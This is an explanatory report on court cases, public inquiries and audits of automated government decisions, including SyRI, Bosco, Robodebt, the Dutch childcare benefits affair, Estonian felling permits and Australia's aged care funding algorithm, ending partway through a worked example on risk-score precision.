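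Claimants can also challenge benefit cuts under disability law, and an agency cannot defeat that challenge by sending a clearer decision letter. In *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that needlessly keeping disabled people in institutions is discrimination. *How Automated Benefits Determinations Violate Disabled People's Constitutional Due Process Rights* (2021), by the disability rights organisation DREDF, describes a federal appeals court ruling that applied this to cuts in home-support budgets severe enough to put people at serious risk of having to move into an institution. DREDF calls it one of the first appeals court rulings to use *Olmstead* against a benefits tool informed by an algorithm. The argument concerns how much help people end up with, so it applies equally whether a formula, a nurse or a budget committee made the cut. It cannot help someone whose unemployment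 benefit stops, because nobody goes into an institution as a direct result.

Little of this carries over to permits, because a person applying for one usually has nothing yet that due process protects.

### SyRI and the right to privacy

Claimants in Europe may be able to challenge a risk assessment system in court before they lose money. The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) let public bodies combine their data on residents, including work, taxes, housing, education, debts and benefits, and apply a secret risk model to find possible fraud. If the model flagged someone, the authorities could investigate them and keep a report on them for up to two years. Human rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers sued the state, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled in their favour.

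The court relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets the state interfere with private life for a good reason, but only if the law strikes a fair balance between the benefit to society and the intrusion. The judges accepted that preventing fraud was a good reason and that governments may use new technology for it. They ruled against SyRI because the government had not disclosed the model or the factors it considered. The state said the model was a simple decision tree, but the judges could not check this. The authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem neighbourhoods, and the judges could not tell whether it discriminated. The law also did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

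The Dutch judges found that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life even if nothing further happens, whereas the majority in the American case *Cahoo* considered an internal fraud flag legally harmless until the state took something from the person. Someone who learned that a secret model had flagged her as a likely fraudster, but who had lost nothing, would therefore have had a case in the Netherlands but probably not in Michigan.

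The ruling ended SyRI, and the government did not appeal. The court did not decide whether a risk report counts as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, and it did not prohibit risk scores. A more transparent law with better safeguards might have passed the court's test. The Dutch parliament has since adopted a wider law on data sharing between organisations, which campaigners have nicknamed "Super SyRI".

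### The source code of Bosco

In 2018, Civio asked for the code of Bosco, Spain's electricity-discount program, because it had become concerned that the program was refusing people who were entitled to the discount. It was not challenging a decision or a law. Two courts ruled against Civio, but in November 2024 the Supreme Court agreed to hear its appeal and decide whether the code should be released (Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025)).

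On 11 September 2025, in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Tribunal Supremo ordered the ministry to hand over Bosco's code. The court treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the authorities, not only as a principle that should guide them. The transparency law allows exceptions for interests such as security and intellectual property, but the court found that the public's interest in checking whether Bosco applies the legal conditions correctly outweighed them.

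Observacom's *Spanish Supreme Court recognizes the right to access the source code* says that the state cannot invoke intellectual property to prevent public scrutiny. This slightly overstates the ruling, because the court balanced competing interests and could strike a different balance for another program, such as a fraud score. Bosco, by contrast, is a rule engine whose conditions are already in the law, so a dishonest applicant would learn little from its code. Wisner Glusko (2025), in *El impacto del Caso Bosco*, sees the judgment as consolidating algorithmic transparency in Spain, which is fair, though the judgment helps most with programs like Bosco.

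The judgment gave Civio the chance to look for faulty rules in Bosco, but it did not find that the program had wrongly refused anyone, and it did not award anyone the discount. The case took about seven years, during which households continued to apply for the discount through a program they could not check.

### The French family-benefits score

The French case comes closest to testing whether an agency may use risk scores on its claimants at all. In October 2024 La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association, and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the national family-benefits agency, CNAF, from scoring households. The 14 include an association that helps young people claim their rights (La Quadrature du Net, *Application Instituting Proceedings*, 2024). Ten more organisations, including the CGT trade union confederation, joined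 in January 2026.

The claimants mainly argue that the agency processes the personal data of millions of people to choose far fewer for checks, which is more intrusion than data protection law allows. They also argue that the score discriminates, because details associated with poverty, disability or raising children alone make a household more likely to be checked. Under indirect discrimination law, a criterion that looks neutral can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, supported the discrimination claim in an opinion sent to the court in October 2025, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026).

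CNAF has publicly defended the score as a way of finding payment errors, which occur more often in households whose income and circumstances change. This may well be true, and it makes the discrimination claim harder to decide than the notice claims in the United States, because a better letter or a new round of public comments would not settle it. The judges would have to consider whether more accurate selection justifies checking some groups much more often than others, and they would need to know how much accuracy the agency would lose by leaving out the disputed details.

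The claimants have asked the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose SCHUFA ruling treated a private credit score as an automated decision. A referral would delay the outcome, but it could clarify for every member state whether that ruling also covers a public score that only selects people for checks.

Meanwhile, CNAF introduced and published a new version of the model in January 2026. La Quadrature du Net (2026) then asked for the version in use when the agency made the contested decision, and had received no reply when it filed further observations in February. The claimants had already given the court an internal CNAF study of both versions. The judges may condemn software that the agency no longer uses if they look mainly at the old model, but much of the evidence the claimants have gathered since 2024 will matter less if they look only at the new one.

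The written phase of the case was due to close at the end of January 2026, and La Quadrature du Net expected a public hearing that spring. The Conseil d'État does not appear to have published a ruling by early December 2026.

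## Court cases over automated permits and licences

In most of the known cases about permitting software, an environmental group or a neighbour sues because the authority approved somebody else's application, whereas claimants who sue over benefit software usually want their own payment restored. The two best-documented permitting disputes concern farms in the Netherlands and forests in Estonia.

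### What AERIUS calculates

Nitrogen compounds from livestock, traffic and industry can settle far from their source and damage habitats such as raised bogs. Too much nitrogen was reaching 118 of the 162 Dutch Natura 2000 sites, which are nature areas protected by EU law, according to *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), a judgment of the Raad van State, the country's highest general administrative court. Authorities must assess any project that could significantly affect such a site before approving it. These assessments had become so complex and expensive that permits for farms, roads and housing stalled.

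In July 2015 the government introduced a national programme, known as the PAS, to restart permitting. Officials forecast how much planned measures would reduce nitrogen, and reserved part of the expected reduction for new activities. Applicants then used a program called AERIUS to work out how much of this reserve they needed. AERIUS uses a project's emissions of ammonia and nitrogen oxides to calculate the deposition, the amount of nitrogen that will land on each protected site, in moles per hectare per year. If the result exceeded the limit for a site, which was either 0.05 or 1 mol, the applicant needed a share of the reserve. Nobody assessed increases below the limit, and applicants did not have to report those below 0.05 mol.

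The provinces issued permits that referred to one assessment of the whole programme, without assessing each farm's effect on a bog separately. An objector therefore had to dispute the figure from AERIUS, the national forecast, or both. By the end of 2016, businesses and public bodies had filed 4,299 permit applications and 3,103 notifications of smaller increases.

### What the objectors could not check

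Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, a volunteer association that restores bogs in the Peel region, challenged six farm permits that the province of Noord-Brabant had granted in December 2015. One allowed a new farm with 300 dairy cows and 320 pigs, with a calculated increase of up to 2.99 mol on a nearby bog. For an expanding dairy farm, the calculated increases on two bogs were 0.18 and 0.06 mol. The threshold was 0.05 mol, so a small error in the model could change how the programme treated an increase like 0.06 mol.

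The association argued that outsiders could hardly find out what premises, forecasts and calculations lay behind the PAS and AERIUS. It also pointed to an unexplained gap between measured and calculated levels of ammonia in the air. RIVM, the national institute for public health and the environment, took over AERIUS in 2015 and 2016. It found that the tool handled emissions and deposition correctly and had no unexplained differences from RIVM's other air-quality systems. This is decent evidence that AERIUS follows accepted Dutch methods, but it does not explain the gap between measured and calculated ammonia, because models that share a wrong assumption can agree with each other.

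In May 2017 the Raad van State ruled on the transparency complaint. It reasoned that if a program is a black box to the people it affects, they cannot properly check the decision and are at a disadvantage in court. As Benhadi (2019) summarises the resulting rule in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, an authority must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind an automated decision in full, in good time, in a suitable form and without waiting for a request. The judges also wanted better support for some of the programme's choices, data and assumptions (Raad van State, 2018).

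This Dutch rule gives objectors more than most benefit claimants have had. In Idaho, claimants had to sue to get the state's budget formula. The rule also does not depend on personal data, so an association or a company can rely on it, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR protects only individuals. De Bellis's *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* treats the rule as part of general Dutch law, based on the duties to give reasons and to prepare decisions carefully, and applies it to a hypothetical tax case.

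In 2018 the Raad van State narrowed the duty to publish. An authority must publish unasked only the data, choices and assumptions that are specific to the decision, and can supply standard data on request. This is sensible, since publishing the whole model with each of several thousand permits would help nobody, but the errors that matter most are probably in the standard data. If the standard emission figure for a type of barn is 10 percent too low, AERIUS will underestimate the emissions of every farm with that type of barn, and an objector who sees only the number of cows and the type of barn will not notice the error. A group with the right expertise can request the standard data and check it on behalf of everyone else, but only if it knows that the data is worth requesting.

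The Raad van State had also asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the programme complied with EU nature law, and received the answer in November 2018. In *Uitspraak 201600614/3/R2* (2019), it ruled that authorities could not use the programme to grant permits, because the programme counted on future improvements that were not certain. Transparency was not the deciding issue. Businesses that had only filed a notification were left without valid permission. They had followed the software's result correctly, but the forecast behind it was at fault. The AERIUS software remained in use after the programme ended.

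### Estonia's felling permits

An Estonian forest owner who wants to cut down trees files a forest notification with the Environmental Board. Once registered, the notification serves as a felling permit. Software checks each notification against the rules and the official registers. It registers notifications that raise no problem and sends the rest to an official. According to the National Audit Office (Riigikontroll, 2025), a specialist then considers, among other things, the rules and management plan for the protected area and the action plan for any protected species. On Natura 2000 sites, the specialist weighs the effects of the felling or makes a preliminary assessment, and can order fieldwork if the data are old or incomplete.

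The software therefore selects which forests a person looks at, and its accuracy depends on the registers. Riigikontroll found that the software could not always detect that a protected species lived on a site. For example, approval was automatic for a yew habitat on the island of Saaremaa. Elsewhere, someone recorded lady's slipper orchids in June 2018, but the observation did not reach the register until August 2019, months after the owner had clear-cut the site that spring.

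Objectors, many of them backed by a campaign group, brought a large number of cases, arguing that the Board had no clear legal basis for automatic approval and that it was using a simplified procedure where disputed facts called for the full one. The Estonian expert in Zußner and Wang describes two rulings from December 2022 in which the Tallinn Administrative Court rejected these arguments. The judges found that a person had entered the data and that the system could not exercise discretion. It only checked whether a notification complied with the rules and referred problem cases to an official. They accepted that a failure to refer a case would be a reason to rule for the objectors, but found that nobody had shown such a failure. The Board remained responsible for the decision, whatever tools it used.

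The finding that the software exercised no discretion is reassuring only if the case needed none. Whoever writes the referral rules decides in advance which cases need discretion, and an objector may find it hard to prove that a particular forest should have been referred to an official when no official has looked at it.

### The Supreme Court's ruling of 2023

Estonia's Supreme Court, the Riigikohus, took a stricter view in a separate case in September 2023. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Päraküla selts MTÜ vs. Environmental Board*, the Environmental Board had registered ten notifications in May 2021, covering 8.5 hectares, with clear-cutting on 4.4 of them. The land was in the core of the "green network", natural areas that Estonian land-use plans set aside to preserve ecosystems. A local association said that 20 endangered bird species lived there and that, because the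 Board had given no reasons, nobody could tell whether it had considered them. Two lower courts dismissed the complaints.

The Supreme Court reversed them and declared the approvals unlawful. Before registering a felling in the green network, the Board must check whether the network will continue to function, taking other effects into account. The software had not assessed this in the individual case. The Riigikohus' *Riigikohtu praktika ülevaade* (2023) says that under the ruling, an authority that uses an automated system is responsible for the lawfulness of its decisions, and must make sure that the data are correct, complete and current and that the system follows every applicable rule. ERR News' *Estonia's top court* reports that if the technology cannot meet these requirements, a person must take part in the decision.

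This goes well beyond the 2022 rulings. For instance, the late entry of the orchids in the register would now be treated as the Board's responsibility rather than as bad luck. The Estonian expert cites only the 2022 rulings in the answers on the refused bonus and the kiosk, which makes Estonian law look more permissive about automation than it is.

The ruling left the software in place. The judges said the ruling gave no grounds for suspending all registrations in the green network, and that protecting the network did not require a ban on clear-cutting. They also rejected the argument that the Board should have assessed the effect on the climate, because one felling could not stop Estonia from meeting its climate targets and no rules existed for dividing the combined effect among applicants. The Dutch programme had such a method for nitrogen, and its failure shows how much depends on the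 national forecast.

### Neighbours and associations

The Supreme Court also found that the Board should have told the public about the notification before registering it. The court said it would be enough to publish the notification in the information system and allow a week or ten days for comments. The Board and the climate ministry later argued that a new rule had solved this by requiring owners, from July 2024, to wait ten days after receiving a permit before felling. The Supreme Court disagreed in June 2024 because the law requires the authority to hear people before it decides. It also held that the Board must give reasons when it rejects weighty objections, and that the cost of writing them does not excuse it from doing so.

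Vaarmari and Palts (2024), in *Raielubade andmise vaidlused kohtupraktikas 2024. aastal*, review this ruling and others. A campaign group that has brought some of these suits commissioned the review, which nonetheless includes defeats such as the June 2024 case. The claimant, a neighbour, feared that felling would remove a barrier against noise and dust from a planned mine. The judges found that the Board had wrongly failed to hear the neighbour but let the permit stand, because the noise would have stayed within the legal limit even without the trees. A forest owner has no general duty to keep trees standing for someone else's benefit.

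Associations can challenge permits on environmental grounds, while an individual cannot sue on behalf of the public interest. In February 2024 an appeals court followed the 2023 ruling and found for a group that had lost in 2022, because the land-use plans had never really considered the effects of felling. In November 2024 the same court rejected a complaint about small-scale felling to remove damaged or diseased trees, which it thought could not endanger the network.

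Automatic approval also makes it hard to know what to challenge, and when. The Riigikohus ruled in December 2022 that the usual deadline of 30 days from publication in the forest register does not apply to an association that the Board has not informed directly. Such a group must instead bring its challenge without unreasonable delay after learning of the permit. In January 2024 the Riigikohus (2024) allowed groups to challenge many permits in one complaint, but required them to mark where the forests are. A group therefore cannot ask a court for a general order stopping the Board from registering fellings it has not properly assessed, whereas Dutch campaigners challenged the whole SyRI fraud system.

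Applicants wait longer when officials are involved. The Board is supposed to decide within 15 working days, or 30 if it needs an expert assessment or another body's approval. In June 2024 it told people with pending notifications that it had extended the deadline to December, according to *Soovitus Keskkonnaamet*, a recommendation to the Board from the Chancellor of Justice, who reviews whether Estonian authorities respect the law. Other legal duties probably contributed to the delay, so it can't be attributed to the 2023 ruling alone.

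### A New York property-tax case

The nearest American case, a New York state court judgment cited by De Bellis, concerns tax. An algorithm had reassessed property values, and owners whose properties had lost value did not get lower taxes. The court relied on the principle that authorities must not act arbitrarily or capriciously.

Suppose two neighbouring houses are each worth $300,000 and taxed at 1 percent, so each owner pays $3,000. One house rises to $330,000 and the other falls to $270,000. The bills should now be $3,300 and $2,700, but if the authority applies only increases, the second owner still pays $3,000. If the algorithm valued both houses correctly, an audit of its valuations would find nothing wrong, but the owners could still show the unfairness from their tax bills, without seeing any code.

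This argument could help people refused a permit or licence, who often have no property interest that due process protects. A claim that an authority acted arbitrarily does not require such an interest, though courts usually give officials some discretion.

### Building permits and trading licences

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on software that makes or drafts decisions about zoning, building permits or trading licences. Much of this software is still new, and an official normally signs the result. Existing remedies also make it easy to resolve a dispute without ruling on the software. When an English homeowner appeals against the refusal of an extension, a planning inspector decides the application afresh and does not need to find out how the council's software reached its recommendation. A neighbour who objects to an approval has to seek judicial review, which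 costs more and considers only whether the council acted lawfully.

A court that followed the Estonian reasoning would probably let a city approve a garage by software if the only conditions were its height and its distance from the boundary. It would require an official if the plan also protected the neighbours' light or the character of the street. The German rule similarly excludes full automation where the authority has discretion, but the Estonian test also covers the accuracy of the data. Even a simple check of height and distance would be unlawful if the council's map put the boundary in the wrong place.

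Courts can do less about a wrong approval than about a wrong benefit refusal, because a state can repay a claimant years later, as Michigan did, but a court cannot restore a mature forest after it is felled. Estonian judges sometimes halt felling while a case continues. If the permit expires during the case, the claimant can ask for a declaration that it was unlawful, which may improve later decisions but does not repair the site.

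Wrong approvals may also never reach a court. Under the Dutch programme, if AERIUS had wrongly calculated an increase as below 0.05 mol, there would have been no notification to challenge.

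## Public inquiries into automated benefit decisions

In a court case, the public usually learns only what the parties put in evidence. Royal commissions, parliamentary committees, data protection authorities and ombudsmen can demand internal documents and ask who knew about a problem and when. Their inquiries into automated decisions have mostly concerned benefits. The closest equivalent for permits is probably the Estonian audit office's work on tree felling.

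### Robodebt

Most Australian working-age benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, and claimants report their earnings to Centrelink every two weeks. The tax office holds yearly totals. Centrelink had long compared these totals with claimants' reports, and its staff followed up about 20,000 mismatches a year, sometimes by asking employers for payslips. The scheme that became known as Robodebt began as a trial in 2015 and went online in 2016. Software then sent up to 20,000 letters a week about mismatches, and claimants had to explain them, sometimes with payslips several years old. If a claimant did not reply, or only confirmed the yearly total, the software spread that total evenly over the period of employment and calculated a debt.

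Suppose a casual worker, whose employer lists her as employed all year, earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. She claims benefit only in the fortnights without work and correctly reports zero income. To simplify the real formula, suppose the benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Her income for the year is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

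| Each fortnight without work | In fact | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $550 | $550 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $100 |
| Benefit paid | $550 | $550 |
| Debt | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to $5,850, and Centrelink could add a 10 percent recovery fee. For people who claim only when they have no work, any averaging error favours the agency, because they earned nothing in the fortnights they claimed and averaging can only add earnings. Another worker might earn $1,000 every fortnight, claim in 13 of them and hide his wages. His $5,850 debt would be genuine, but his yearly total would be the same, so an official with only the tax record could not tell the two workers apart.

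This was also the legal problem, because entitlement depended on income in each fortnight. A yearly total did not prove that anyone owed money, and neither did a claimant's silence. The government conceded the point in the Federal Court in November 2019, in a case that Deanna Amato brought after Centrelink took her tax refund.

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, then examined how the scheme had lasted so long. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised that averaging income over a year might not be consistent with the legislation. An early brief to the minister, Scott Morrison, raised the need for a change in the law, but the proposal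 that went to cabinet said none was necessary. Holmes found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled by not asking why, a finding he rejects.

The warnings continued after the launch. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal, including Carney, who later wrote *The Automated Welfare State*, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal these rulings to the tribunal's higher level, which publishes its decisions, and kept averaging other people's income. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also examined the scheme in 2017, and Holmes found that officials had misled the office. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that averaging was not a lawful basis for these debts, and the department never had the draft finalised.

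In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class action settlement and put the unlawful debts at $1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about $751 million of this from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly $2,000 each. It repaid the money, cancelled the remaining debts and added $112 million in compensation, less than $300 per person. In September 2025, after the commission's evidence had prompted an appeal, the government agreed to pay another $475 million. Holmes also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts.

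### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and later have to show what they paid for care. For years the tax administration demanded back the whole benefit from parents who had often only made a mistake on a form. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and by 2025 officials had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

Commentators often call this an algorithm scandal. From 2013 the administration did use a model, trained on past cases, to score applications for risk, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Between March 2016 and October 2018, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

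The administration also used nationality outside the model. The authority found that it had kept records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens without needing them, and had used nationality in its searches for organised fraud. The authority later fined the administration €2.75 million. In 2014 a special team stopped payments to families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven, because it suspected the agency. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of these families. The model's nationality input cannot explain what happened to them, because the administration added it only in 2016.

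Under the administration's "all-or-nothing" reading of the law, parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs had to repay the entire benefit. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, the benefit covers €10,000, and the parents can prove they paid only €1,700 of their €2,000 share. They would owe the full €10,000, whereas a reduction in proportion to the missing €300 would leave them owing €250. Officials could also classify a large debt as the result of intent or gross negligence, which usually ruled out an affordable repayment plan. The Raad van State, which had objected to black-box nitrogen calculations in 2017, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

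No inquiry quantified how much each of these causes contributed. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", December 2020), a parliamentary committee laid most of the blame on the harsh law, on officials who treated whole groups of parents as suspects, and on the judges who let them. That weighting seems right. A discriminatory model would still have been unlawful under a proportionate recovery rule, but a check would seldom have ruined a family. With the all-or-nothing rule, families would have been ruined even if the model had been perfectly fair, though they would have been different families. The use of nationality mainly helps explain why so many of the victims had a migrant background.

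### How Australia's aged care tool sets a budget

After Robodebt, Holmes recommended that people affected by automated decisions get a plain-language explanation and a clear way to seek review, and that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could check them. A little over two years later, Australia began using software to decide how much home care an older person can receive.

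The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) dates from July 2024. An assessor visits or telephones the older person and records their health, mobility and circumstances. If the answers call for it, the assessor adds one or more of 11 clinically validated questionnaires, which cover matters such as memory, continence and depression. An algorithm then assigns the person one of eight funding levels in the Support at Home programme, worth roughly $11,000 to $78,000 a year, places them in a more basic programme, or finds them ineligible. A separate algorithm decides how urgently they need the money.

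The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released internal papers under freedom of information law that describe three layers in the funding algorithm. The first is what the person can do unaided. The second is how well their needs are already met, so two women with the same difficulties could get different results if one has a daughter who cooks for her and the other lives alone. The third adds "compounding factors", which make a case more complicated than others with similar abilities and support. Regression equations, whose weights statisticians fit to data, calculate this third layer. The legal rules set out the first two layers but not these equations. The national audit office (ANAO) calls the algorithm rules-based, which is only partly right.

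### Why assessors lost the override

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance said assessors could override the tool's result, but the department removed the override before the new aged care law took effect on 1 November 2025. The department called the change a clarification and planned to email the revised manual to assessment staff on 31 October, the day before they had to follow it. An assessor who thinks someone needs level 4 must accept level 3 if the software returns it. Assessors may still override the result to recommend short-term help, such as end-of-life care, or a place in a residential home. There is no exception for First Nations people, although assessors can choose questionnaires designed for them. The software still has an override button, but the department planned to monitor its use and raise any misuse with the organisations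 that employ the assessors.

The department cited the Aged Care Act, which requires officials to follow the criteria in the rules when they set a funding level. The department reads those rules as allowing no other level, so an assessor who departed from the software would be acting unlawfully. The legal reason does not explain why the government wrote the rules that way, and the government could rewrite them.

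The government's better argument is that letting assessors decide can be unfair, because people with the same needs can get different budgets depending on who visits them. Arkansas replaced its nurses' judgement for the same reason. Money for aged care is also limited, so if assessors mostly used an override to raise budgets, the government would have to spend more or make other people wait longer.

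The argument assumes that the algorithm is good enough to do without an override, but the evidence for this was thin. Officials prepared to tell assessors that the algorithm was based on more than 22,000 assessments from a 2023 trial of the questions. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed that data for the department, mainly to judge whether it would suit a system working alongside human funding decisions. It advised that it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before it affected anyone's funding. The review did not cover whether the software could replace a human decision-maker. Taylor Fry also found that assessors had used the questionnaires on incontinence and depression with fewer than 3 percent of participants, at most 660 people each. This was probably because few people met the criteria, but it left little data about those who did.

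The department also collected more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 and used them to adjust the algorithm. If assessors had more freedom to override results that year, as the later restriction implies, the department should have records of how often they disagreed with the software and whether they favoured higher or lower funding. Publishing those figures would help settle the dispute more than the size of the trial does.

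### Complaints and the minister's defence

In February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Rae replied that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" but relies on it (HelloCare, 2026, *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors*). This is accurate but incomplete, because the assessor supplies the facts and can use clinical judgement when choosing and answering questionnaires, but has no say in the resulting funding level.

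That gives assessors a reason to adjust their answers until the software returns the level they think is right. Nobody has reported how often this happens. If it is common, the department would be wrong to treat the recorded answers as neutral evidence of people's needs, and the software would be less consistent than it looks.

Lynda Henderson, who helped design Australia's aged care algorithm, told Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* of her "fury" at what the government had made of it. The article recommends using the algorithm as a guide, letting assessors depart from it when circumstances warrant, and refining it with the resulting data. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) criticises the system as flawed for people with motor neurone disease, which can worsen within weeks. In June the government gave them a separate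 priority route. A rule for one named disease is easy to add, but people with rarer illnesses that progress as fast would have to secure a separate rule for each illness.

Aged Care Insite argues that each of the tool's 11 questionnaires has its own error rate and that these errors compound when the tool combines the results. This is probably overstated, because assessors use only some of the questionnaires with each person, and errors in a combined score can partly cancel out. The article's stronger objection is that no study has tested how well these combined assessments predict the services people go on to need, so the algorithm's accuracy is unknown.

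Older people have 28 days to ask the department to review a decision. Liao counts 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole financial year 2024–25, a roughly tenfold rise in the monthly rate. Publicity probably accounts for some of the rise. Among the 606 cases it had finished, the department confirmed 92 decisions and changed 132, while 215 people withdrew and 102 requests had no legal standing. It therefore changed 59 percent of the decisions that it either confirmed or changed, but as with the American disability appeals, this is not an error rate. A reviewer who has to apply the same rules can presumably correct a wrong answer in the file but cannot choose another level for someone whose answers are all correct.

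### What the Ombudsman found

Before the new system started, a Senate committee examined whether it was ready to give people timely assessments. The committee was due to report by 1 October 2025, according to the Parliament of Australia. It could hardly have considered the restriction on overrides, because the department was still working that out later in the month. Senators later learned in a budget hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch. The department has referred to a trial, but that trial covered the questions and not the decisions.

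The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation into automated aged care assessments in April 2026. In *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Australian Human Rights Commission warned that a tool can produce unequal results even if it does not directly consider age or other protected characteristics. The Ombudsman published its findings on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), it found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and that the public could not tell from the department's published information how answers turn into results.

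He also found that the department had not complied with two of Holmes's recommendations. One covered reviews, explanations and published algorithms. The other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, but Holmes addressed it to the government as a whole, so it is hard to fault a single department for not complying.

The Ombudsman wrote that, without more transparency, the tool is a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had argued in an internal email that experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was not a black box model. Both descriptions are reasonable, because anyone who has the regression equations can follow them, but the department had not published them. It released more information on 6 October 2026, and the Ombudsman was not yet sure whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

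The investigation did not test whether the funding levels were clinically right. It therefore shows that the process is unfair to people the software misjudges, but not how many such people there are.

In July Rae had announced a partial concession that will let an assessment organisation refer a case to the "system governor" if it believes the tool does not cater for the person's needs, according to SBS News' *Damning admission* (2026). Under the Act, the system governor is the head of the department that runs the tool. Rae expects a small number of such cases. The Ombudsman went further, recommending a law to let the officials who approve assessments substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to its narrower referral route.

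A bill from the opposition senator Anne Ruston, supported by the Greens and the independent David Pocock, would let assessors change the software's result and give everyone assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment. The Senate had not passed it when Liao wrote. For now, assessors cannot change the level the software sets. The government expects the referral route to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year. An older person who received too little in November 2025 may therefore have too small a budget for more than a year before anyone can change the software's result.

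### Britain's child benefit suspensions

In 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), which pays British child benefit, used Home Office travel records to look for families who had moved abroad. If the records showed a departure and no return, HMRC stopped the payments and wrote to ask for proof that the family still lived in the country. About 23,500 families lost their payments.

The travel records did not reliably show where people lived. Some parents had booked flights but never taken them. Others had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, which left no record of their return because there are no routine passport checks at the Irish land border. According to HMRC's own later figures, nearly two-thirds of the families were still entitled to the benefit, so the check was right in little more than a third of cases at best.

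HMRC had reason to expect errors, because nearly half of the families flagged in an earlier pilot were still in Britain. It had also dropped a comparison with payroll records, which would have shown that many of the parents were still working in the country. After complaints from parents and questions from the House of Commons Treasury Committee, it apologised and restored the comparison. If HMRC had written to families before stopping their payments, most of them would have faced only the irritation of a letter, even with the same bad data.

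### Policy failures or algorithmic failures

Some people argue that such affairs are failures of policy, and that officials working by hand would have done the same damage. The Dutch case is the strongest evidence for this view. An official could demand €10,000 back over a €300 discrepancy without using any software, and judges accepted this reading of the statute. The risk model influenced whom the administration checked, but better software would not have reduced the amount it demanded.

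Robodebt's income averaging was simple arithmetic, and it was unlawful whether staff or software did it. But when staff handled 20,000 files a year and could telephone an employer, the method could reach far fewer people, and an official who saw the payslips would have noticed the mistake. Software made each extra letter almost free, and the government's forecast savings depended on sending very large numbers of them. Without automation, the policy would hardly have been worth adopting. Michigan's MiDAS, which spread quarterly wages over weeks, became harmful at scale for much the same reason.

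The ban on overriding the aged care tool is a policy, and the government could end it by amending the rules without changing the software. It is still unclear whether the algorithm's equations give people the right amount. The ban makes any errors in the formula more harmful, because assessors can't correct them. It also took away one of the department's best ways to find errors, since assessors' corrections would show where the formula goes wrong. Overrides would improve decisions only if assessors used them well, which experiments on officials give some reason to doubt, but even badly judged overrides would show where to look for errors.

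The British suspensions combined bad data with a decision to stop payments before asking questions, and either fault alone would have done much less harm.

An agency cannot prevent such failures by testing its software alone. Someone also has to read the legal advice, the forecast of savings and the rule for people who do not reply. Robodebt's program divided the yearly totals correctly, so an auditor who had checked only whether it worked as designed would have passed it.

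## Audits of the models that select claimants for checks

A risk score can work as its designers intended and still send many people with correct claims to a check. Suppose an agency pays 100,000 claims a year, 5 percent of them contain an overpayment, and staff can check 2,000. If staff choose claims at random, they will find about 100 overpayments and check about 1,900 correct claims. If they use a score with a precision of 30 percent, meaning that 30 percent of the claims it selects contain an overpayment, they will find 600 overpayments and check 1,400 correct claims. The score finds six times as many overpayments, but most of the people it selects have nothing to repay, and staff miss the other 4,400 overpayments.

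Suppose 20,000 of the claims come from one group, such as single parents, with the same 5 percent base rate. The score assigns this group 800 of the 2,000 checks and is equally precise for everyone.

| | Single parents | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Correct claims | 19,000 | 76,000 |
| Checks | 800 | 1,200 |
| Overpayments found | 240 | 360 |
| Correct claims checked | 560 | 840 |
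| Share of correct claims checked | 2.9% | 1.1% |

A single parent with a correct claim is about 2.7 times as likely to face a check as anyone else with a correct claim, although the agency can truthfully report equal precision. If *c* is the share of a group that staff check, *p* the precision and *b* the base rate:

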